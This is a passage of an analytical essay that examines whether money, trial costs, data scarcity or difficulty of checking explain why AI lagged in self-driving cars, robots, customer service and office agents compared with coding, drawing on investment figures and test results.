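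The best evidence on simple requests that are hard to check is the low ratings customers gave to chats that Taobao's agent finished alone. The agent had apparently learned to complete a request but not to please the customer, which is what we would expect if the practice explanation is right. However, the ratings could also be low because customers rate any machine lower.

### Software and other office work

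Other office work differs from software in both data and checking, so if software is ahead, we can't tell from this comparison alone which difference explains the lead.

Agents do seem to be better at software work than at other work, judging by TheAgentCompany's simulated firm. It is less clear that companies deploy them more widely for it. In McKinsey's survey, 10% of respondents reported scaling agents in software engineering and 11% in knowledge management. These figures probably understate coding's lead, because they cover all respondents, including those whose companies employ few programmers.

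Two other kinds of office work would help to separate a shortage of examples from a lack of automatic checks. Language models already write routine letters fluently, with plentiful examples but no automatic check, which counts against checking as the only constraint. Matching payments to invoices can be checked automatically because the totals have to agree, but the records are private, so there are few public examples.

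A developer could also test this directly by training a model on checked finance tasks. At the labour cost assumed earlier, checked office tasks cost about $860 each to build, so 10,000 finance tasks would cost about $8.6 million. If the model became as good at finance as it is at software, the missing checks were probably the main problem. If it did so in the imaginary firm but failed in real companies, the problem would be their private records and unwritten rules. Developers' attention would still confound the result, because a company that spends $8.6 million on finance is also giving it more attention.

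### When attempts are too poor to check

All these comparisons treat a task as either easy or hard to check, but the difficulty of checking can depend on how good the attempts are. A model that always fails can't learn from even a perfect verifier, so the task looks impossible to train on although the obstacle is the model's lack of skill.

Suppose a piece of work has to meet ten requirements, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. A pass requires all ten:

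| Chance of meeting each requirement | Requirements met on average | Attempts per full success |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4 | About 9,500 |
| 60% | 6 | About 165 |
| 80% | 8 | About 9 |

The model improves steadily, but anyone who looks only at passes sees no progress for a long time and then a sudden jump. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, so a pass-or-fail check would become useful for training only when the model met each requirement a little over 60% of the time. Counting the requirements met would have shown the progress much earlier.

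Xue and colleagues, for example, first trained their robot by starting every simulated attempt at the beginning of the task, and its success rate never passed 10%. Then they recorded 200 demonstrations in the simulator and started each attempt at a random moment from one of them, so the robot sometimes began with the object almost in its hand. With the same rewards, success in simulation rose to nearly 95%. Rudin and colleagues did something similar for walking. A simulated robot that crossed its patch of ground moved on to a harder one, and a robot that covered less than half the required distance went back to an easier one.

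This weakens the argument that a field is stuck because nobody can check its results. Some tasks that look uncheckable today may become trainable once models improve for other reasons, such as practice on programming. Companies can also pay for demonstrations that bring a model's first attempts close enough to succeed.

The argument doesn't apply to every task. Giving partial credit requires knowing what the parts of the task are, and people may disagree about the correct outcome of a disputed charge. Better attempts can also be harder to check, as when the automatic judge for the Remote Labor Index passed too many of the newer models' projects.

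## The argument that money is not enough, premise by premise

Someone who doubts the spending explanation can turn the four fields into an argument with four premises:

1. Demand for AI in these fields was strong, and companies invested very large sums in it.
2. AI still progressed more slowly there than in coding.
3. Nothing except costly trials, scarce data or hard checking explains the gap.
4. More money could not have removed those limits quickly.

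The conclusion is that demand and money are not enough for fast progress.

The first two premises, if true, show that the sums companies spent were not enough. The other two address the objection that a bigger or better-run budget would have worked. The whole argument therefore depends on the claims about money and speed, but part of it would hold even if the claims about the causes of the gap were wrong.

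### Whether the money went into learning

A critic can accept every published figure and still reject the first premise, because companies raise money for many things besides improving AI. Waymo, for instance, raised and borrowed money in 2026 to add cars and expand its service, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026).

The cars account for little of Waymo's money, however. Asplund, in *Booking.com of robotaxi*, written for the investment research firm Sacra, puts the cost of one of Waymo's Jaguars at about $175,000. Waymo had 4,000 cars in early December, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. At that price the fleet would cost $700 million, less than 3% of the $27 billion Waymo has raised. Asplund estimates that the company uses up more than $5 billion a year, and outsiders can't tell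 how much of that goes to engineers and how much to depots, cleaning and remote staff.

The spending on self-driving cars that could be added up earlier came to about $34 billion. Even on the harsh assumption that only a quarter of it went into improving the driving software, that is $8.5 billion. At $2,000 each, the top of the usual price range, this would buy more than four million of the practice tasks that developers use to train coding models. The comparison leaves out computing power, a large cost in both fields, but it suggests that car companies were not short of money to train their software.

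The critic has a better case on robots. Figure AI raised only $1 billion in the round that valued it at $39 billion, though that valuation is often cited as evidence of how much money robots attract. Activant Capital's *Robots* (2026), an investment firm's report, puts the total raised by the five leading Western developers of humanoids and robot models at about $4.6 billion. Part of that money went into factories. Figure's production rose from one robot a day to one an hour in less than 120 days, before it had customers for anywhere near that many.

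The premise is weakest for customer service and company agents. Companies want both, but developers don't publish what they spent making their general models good at refunds or invoices. AI may have lagged in office work partly because developers focused on coding first. So the argument rests mostly on cars and, to a lesser extent, on robots.

The critic can also object that the money came too early. Asplund estimates that the first wave of self-driving companies spent more than $30 billion between 2015 and 2022. In his account, driving became viable again when developers replaced hand-written rules and maps with end-to-end neural networks, single models that learn to turn sensor data directly into driving. On this view, the early spending failed because companies used the wrong method, and the same money would buy far more today.

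That may be true, but the spending explanation still fails. Companies with billions of dollars and a strong reason to find a better method went years without finding one, and the method that eventually emerged drew on language and image research that others had paid for. Asplund's account is also too simple. Waymo belongs to the first wave and still maps every city before it opens there, yet it runs the largest driverless service in the United States. It also wasn't obvious at the time which companies were on the wrong track. In June 2024, Axios' *Generative AI could power the next wave of self-driving cars* (2024) described autonomous vehicle development as "essentially stuck". Waymo's weekly rides have risen at least tenfold since then.

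### Late starts and hand-picked cases

A field that started late can look like one that has stopped improving. If robots follow the same path as coding but three years behind, a comparison in 2026 will show a wide gap, but that gap won't indicate how good robots can become.

Some evidence suggests that robotics got a late start. Until about 2022, according to Activant Capital, engineers had to program a robot separately for each task. Generalist AI, a start-up founded by researchers who had worked on Google DeepMind's robot models, released its first large model in November 2025 and a second in April 2026. The company reports that the average success rate on several dexterous tasks rose from 64% with the first model to 99% with the second. The second model folded 86 T-shirts in a row without help and serviced robot vacuum cleaners more than 200 times in a row.

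These are the company's own tests on tasks it chose. By the 3N rule used earlier for cars, 86 successes in a row show with 95% confidence only that the robot fails less than about 3.5% of the time, and 200 in a row lower that limit to 1.5%. A factory would want a much lower failure rate. Still, after a jump of 35 percentage points in five months, the field doesn't seem to have reached its ceiling.

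Self-driving cars follow the same pattern, but more slowly. Motional, a robotaxi company backed by Hyundai, removed the human supervisors from its cars in Las Vegas on 2 December 2026, according to The Straits Times. Waymo had done so in its public service near Phoenix six years earlier.

Defenders of the premise can reply that the late start explains less than it seems to. Google DeepMind's RT-2, the model that established the current approach to robot learning, appeared in mid-2023, and the coding test SWE-bench appeared that October. Measured from those dates, robot learning and AI coding are about the same age. Three years later, many programmers give AI much of their work, while the five Western robot companies in Activant Capital's comparison had deployed fewer than 400 robots in total.

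The reply works for the method but not for the money, because much of the funding is too recent to have shown results. Robots of all kinds received about 4.5% of the world's venture capital in 2025 and about 10% in the first months of 2026, by Activant Capital's count. The premise is safe as a claim that robots progressed more slowly than coding up to 2026, but it is a guess as a prediction that they will keep doing so after several more years of heavy funding. For customer service, even the claim about the past is doubtful, because AI's test scores on routine requests have risen about as impressively as its scores in coding.

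Another problem is that people discuss cars, robots, customer service and office agents together because progress in them disappointed someone. Suppose twenty fields received equally heavy investment, and each had a 20% chance of going slowly for reasons unrelated to trials, data or checking, such as bad management or bad luck. We would expect four slow fields. A writer who picked out those four could easily find something they had in common and mistake it for the cause. Coding is also a selected case, because AI has done best there, so the comparison is between an unusually fast field and unusually slow ones.

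How much the selection of cases matters depends on the claim. One real counterexample refutes the claim that enough money always brings fast progress, however that example was found. Selection does weaken the third premise, which is about causes. Comparisons within a field, such as robots that run against robots that handle objects, reduce the problem because each includes work that went quickly, but somebody chose those pairs too.

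A better test would start with every field that had received, say, $1 billion of investment by the end of 2022. Researchers would rate each field on the cost of trials, the supply of data and how easily results can be checked, and only then look at how far AI had come. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index could be a starting point, but it would have to cover physical work too.

### Regulation, safety standards, liability and hardware

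The third premise, that nothing else explains the gap, is a strong claim. Unlike programs that edit code, self-driving cars need permission to operate, can kill people and depend on expensive machines.

**Regulation.** The R Street Institute's *Waymo's Arizona rollout is a black eye for the Golden State* blames California's slow and prescriptive rules for Waymo's decision to launch in Arizona instead. Axios' *Why Waymo could face roadblocks* reported in March 2026 that about half the country permitted driverless cars. In June 2026, Waymo was operating in ten American cities but not in New York, where the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions opposed it, according to Popa's *New York City has defeated Waymo* (2026). A bill in Washington, D.C., would limit each operator to 200 vehicles and postpone commercial service until 2028, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos quiere regular los robotaxis*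 (2026).

Regulation has clearly reduced the number of places with robotaxis, but it explains much less about when the first ones arrived. Nevada allowed self-driving cars on public roads in June 2011, more than nine years before members of the public could ride in one without a safety driver. Arizona was permissive too, with rules that dealt mainly with safety and legal liability, according to the Arizona Technology Council's *Policymakers tread the swirling waters of AI innovation*. Waymo was testing cars near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat from October 2017, and its chief executive, John Krafcik, declared that "fully self-driving cars are here", as Hughes's *Driverless Cars Arrive in Phoenix* reported at the time. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Arizona three years later.

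Some regulation is also a response to poor driving, so that regulation can't be an independent cause. California banned Waymo from its freeways after the cars repeatedly drove into roadworks. In November, the federal road safety regulator began investigating the software fix meant to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses, according to Dnistran in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*.

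**Self-driving cars are held to a stricter safety standard than code.** People accept code that often fails, because a programmer can find the fault and undo it, but they won't accept a car that often fails. The standard also affects how much testing is needed. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, showing that a car kills 20% less often than human drivers takes 40 times as many test miles as showing that it kills no more often.

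This seems to me the best objection to the third premise as worded, but it changes the premise more than it refutes it. The cost of proving that a system is good enough is the number of trials multiplied by the cost of each, and the standard determines how many trials are needed. A strict standard therefore slows a field by making its trials expensive in total. The objection does add that people could speed up a field without spending more, by accepting more failures.

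**Liability.** A company that pays for its cars' accidents has reason to delay launching them, and a shop may hesitate to let an AI agent promise refunds that the shop would have to honour. Nobody appears to have measured how long these worries delayed any of the four fields. Liability also doesn't explain why companies in the same place did so differently. Cruise and Waymo both ran driverless cars in San Francisco in 2023, under the same laws, and only Waymo is still there.

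**Hardware.** Waabi, a Canadian company that develops self-driving trucks, is the clearest example of hardware delaying deployment. According to BetaKit's *Waabi COO says company’s autonomous trucks are ready for deployment*, chief operating officer Lior Ron said in September 2026 that Waabi's software was ready to use "today" and that the company was waiting for Volvo to finish validating the truck. He expected Volvo to finish by the end of the year and Waabi to deploy in Texas in early 2027. In FreightWaves' *Beyond the highway*, Ron said Waabi can safely remove the driver only when the manufacturer has a truck with backup systems that it is willing to approve.

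If he is right, hardware has delayed Waabi by only months, while others spent a decade on software. But waiting for a partner is a convenient explanation for a software company, and nobody can confirm that the software is ready while a person still sits in the driver's seat. Hands and sensors may matter much more for robots, as Brooks and Abuelsamen argue in different ways. Hardware can't explain the slow progress in customer service or office agents.

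Eclipse, an investor in the British self-driving company Wayve, claims in *Wayve’s road to industrial scale* that the biggest reason so few impressive demonstrations become industrial products is that many founders and investors have never scaled up a hardware business. Ford, General Motors and Apple had all scaled up hardware many times, and their self-driving projects ended anyway. Tesla, which makes cars in very large numbers, aimed to build about 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and shipped about 150, by Activant Capital's count.

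These rival causes mostly affect deployment. A regulator can keep a robot out of a hospital, but permits and lawsuits don't explain why Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded on only about half of a set of difficult tasks, or why agents failed 97.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. The third premise is therefore much stronger as a claim about skill than about deployment. For the deployment of cars, the explanation has to include politics, and for company agents it may have to include the slow reorganisation that the J-curve describes.

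### Whether newer companies need less money

The fourth premise would be doubtful if companies were already getting past the old limits cheaply. Asplund thinks that new methods give Wayve and Waabi "a shot at" building self-driving systems with three to five times less capital than the first wave. He gives totals for each company but no calculation. The table shows what three older companies raised or spent, divided by what Wayve and Waabi have raised.

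| Older company | Compared with Wayve ($2.8 billion) | Compared with Waabi ($1.28 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora ($3.46 billion) | 1.2 times | 2.7 times |
| Cruise (more than $10 billion) | 3.6 times | 7.8 times |
| Waymo (more than $27 billion) | 9.6 times | 21 times |

Only one of the six ratios falls between three and five. The estimate is a rough impression, and the totals are not comparable because Waymo has also spent money on running and expanding a large service.

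Wayve and Waabi still have a person in the driver's seat, so they have not yet reached the driverless stage that cost the older companies so much. Wayve opened its first public robotaxi service in London in September with a supervisor behind the wheel and authorisation for 15 cars, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*. During a demonstration two days earlier, the supervisor briefly took over at a junction near Big Ben, and neither Wayve nor its partner Uber could say when driverless rides would begin. Waabi's trucks began carrying a customer's freight between Dallas and Houston in October, with an observer in the driver's seat, according to Volvo (2026).

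To compare the two generations fairly, we would need to know how much each company had spent by the time it first carried the public or freight with nobody at the wheel. The newer companies haven't done that yet, and Alphabet never published what it spent on Waymo before 2020.

New methods may help least with the remaining step. If Wayve's 15 cars each drove as far as the average Waymo car, about 50,000 miles a year, they would cover 750,000 miles a year. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, it takes 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that a car injures people no more often than human drivers do. Wayve's 15 cars would need more than five years to drive that far, and a hundred cars would need about nine months. Wayve can afford a hundred cars, so money helps here, but it would also need willing riders and a regulator's permission.

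Wayve also plans to put its software in ordinary cars from 2027, with the owner supervising (Wayve, 2026). That would give it miles that other people pay for. Tesla has done this for years. According to Asplund, Tesla's customers drive about a billion supervised miles a month, some 60 times what Waymo's cars drive without anyone at the wheel. Yet Tesla's driverless service is much smaller than Waymo's. Supervised miles provide plenty of examples to learn from, but when the driver takes over, nobody knows for certain what the car would have done.

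The newer companies also start with knowledge that the older ones paid for. Waabi's founder, Raquel Urtasun, was previously chief scientist of Uber's self-driving unit, which spent $2.5 billion before Uber sold it. Some of what Waabi knows about building such a system must have come from there, and its own $1.28 billion doesn't include the cost of acquiring that knowledge.

The objection is more convincing when it concerns particular limits. Urtasun says in FreightWaves' *Waabi proves autonomous truck generalization with Volvo Autonomous Solutions* that moving self-driving software from one model of truck to another used to take more than a year of engineering. Waabi's software had trained only on a Peterbilt truck, and she says it drove a Volvo with differently placed sensors from the first mile, without new data or adjustment. A successful first drive provides little evidence about rare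 failures, but if the result holds up, an obstacle that used to take more than a year to overcome is gone. Urtasun credits the design of her model and contrasts it with rivals who rely on scale, so she would not count it as a success for bigger budgets.

Robots are a clearer example of progress that came from spending elsewhere. Researchers made RT-2 by taking a model that had learned from images and text and training it further on recordings of robots. Most of the cost of the model's general knowledge was outside any robot budget. According to Activant Capital, RT-2 succeeded on 62% of tasks it had never practised, nearly double its predecessor's rate.

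Some researchers expect spending on data to solve the remaining problems in robotics. Generalist AI found that once its robot models were large enough, they improved predictably with more data and computing power, and Xiaomi's researchers concluded that data was the main bottleneck. Generalist now has about 500,000 hours of recordings, about five times Xiaomi's collection, although most of them don't come from robots. It collects them cheaply by paying people to wear recording devices, and adds about 10,000 hours a week.

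If Generalist collects 10,000 hours of data a week, it will take another 18 years to reach ten million hours, the low end of what a general-purpose robot model is said to need. At five times that rate, it would take less than four years. Activant Capital accepts that more data and computing reliably improve robots, but thinks the pace depends on how fast people can collect data, how much proof customers want before they use a robot, how well skills transfer between different machines, and how closely simulators match the real world.

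### Three conclusions about money

The argument's conclusion is easy to confuse with two others, and the four fields bear on each of them differently. A simple formula helps to keep them apart. Suppose that a field has one limit, and that removing it takes

time = m + W/S

where W is the total cost of the work, S is spending per year and m is the time that no amount of money can shorten. With invented values of $6 billion for W and four years for m, spending $1 billion a year removes the limit in ten years, $3 billion a year in six, and $60 billion a year in just over four.

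**Money is not sufficient.** Under the formula, this can mean two things. If m is four years, money is not sufficient for success within three years, but a company that keeps paying will eventually succeed. If m is infinite, because nobody can say what a correct result is, no budget will ever be enough. Self-driving cars are good evidence for the weaker claim, since several companies spent billions over many years without producing a driverless service that lasted. Waymo's success is evidence against the stronger claim, at least for driving within a mapped area. The evidence from office agents is weak for both claims, because we don't know how much developers invested.

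**Money is not necessary.** The four fields can hardly test this, because all of them attracted money. RT-2 shows that a field can gain from investment made for other purposes, but somebody still made that investment. If Karpathy remembers correctly, the history of chess in OpenAI's models suggests that a little attention can be enough when the data already exist. A proper test would need a field where AI improved a lot while nobody was paying to improve it at anything similar. Such a field may be hard to find, because language models have become so general.

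**Money determines how fast a limit is overcome.** Robots are the best evidence for this. Companies that pay for more recordings get them sooner and their models improve, although each extra hour of recordings helps less than the last. Waymo's growth fits too, since a bigger fleet finishes the same test miles sooner. In both cases, companies could buy more of what they lacked. But New York law requires a human operator, and Waymo can't make that law change sooner by adding cars in Phoenix.
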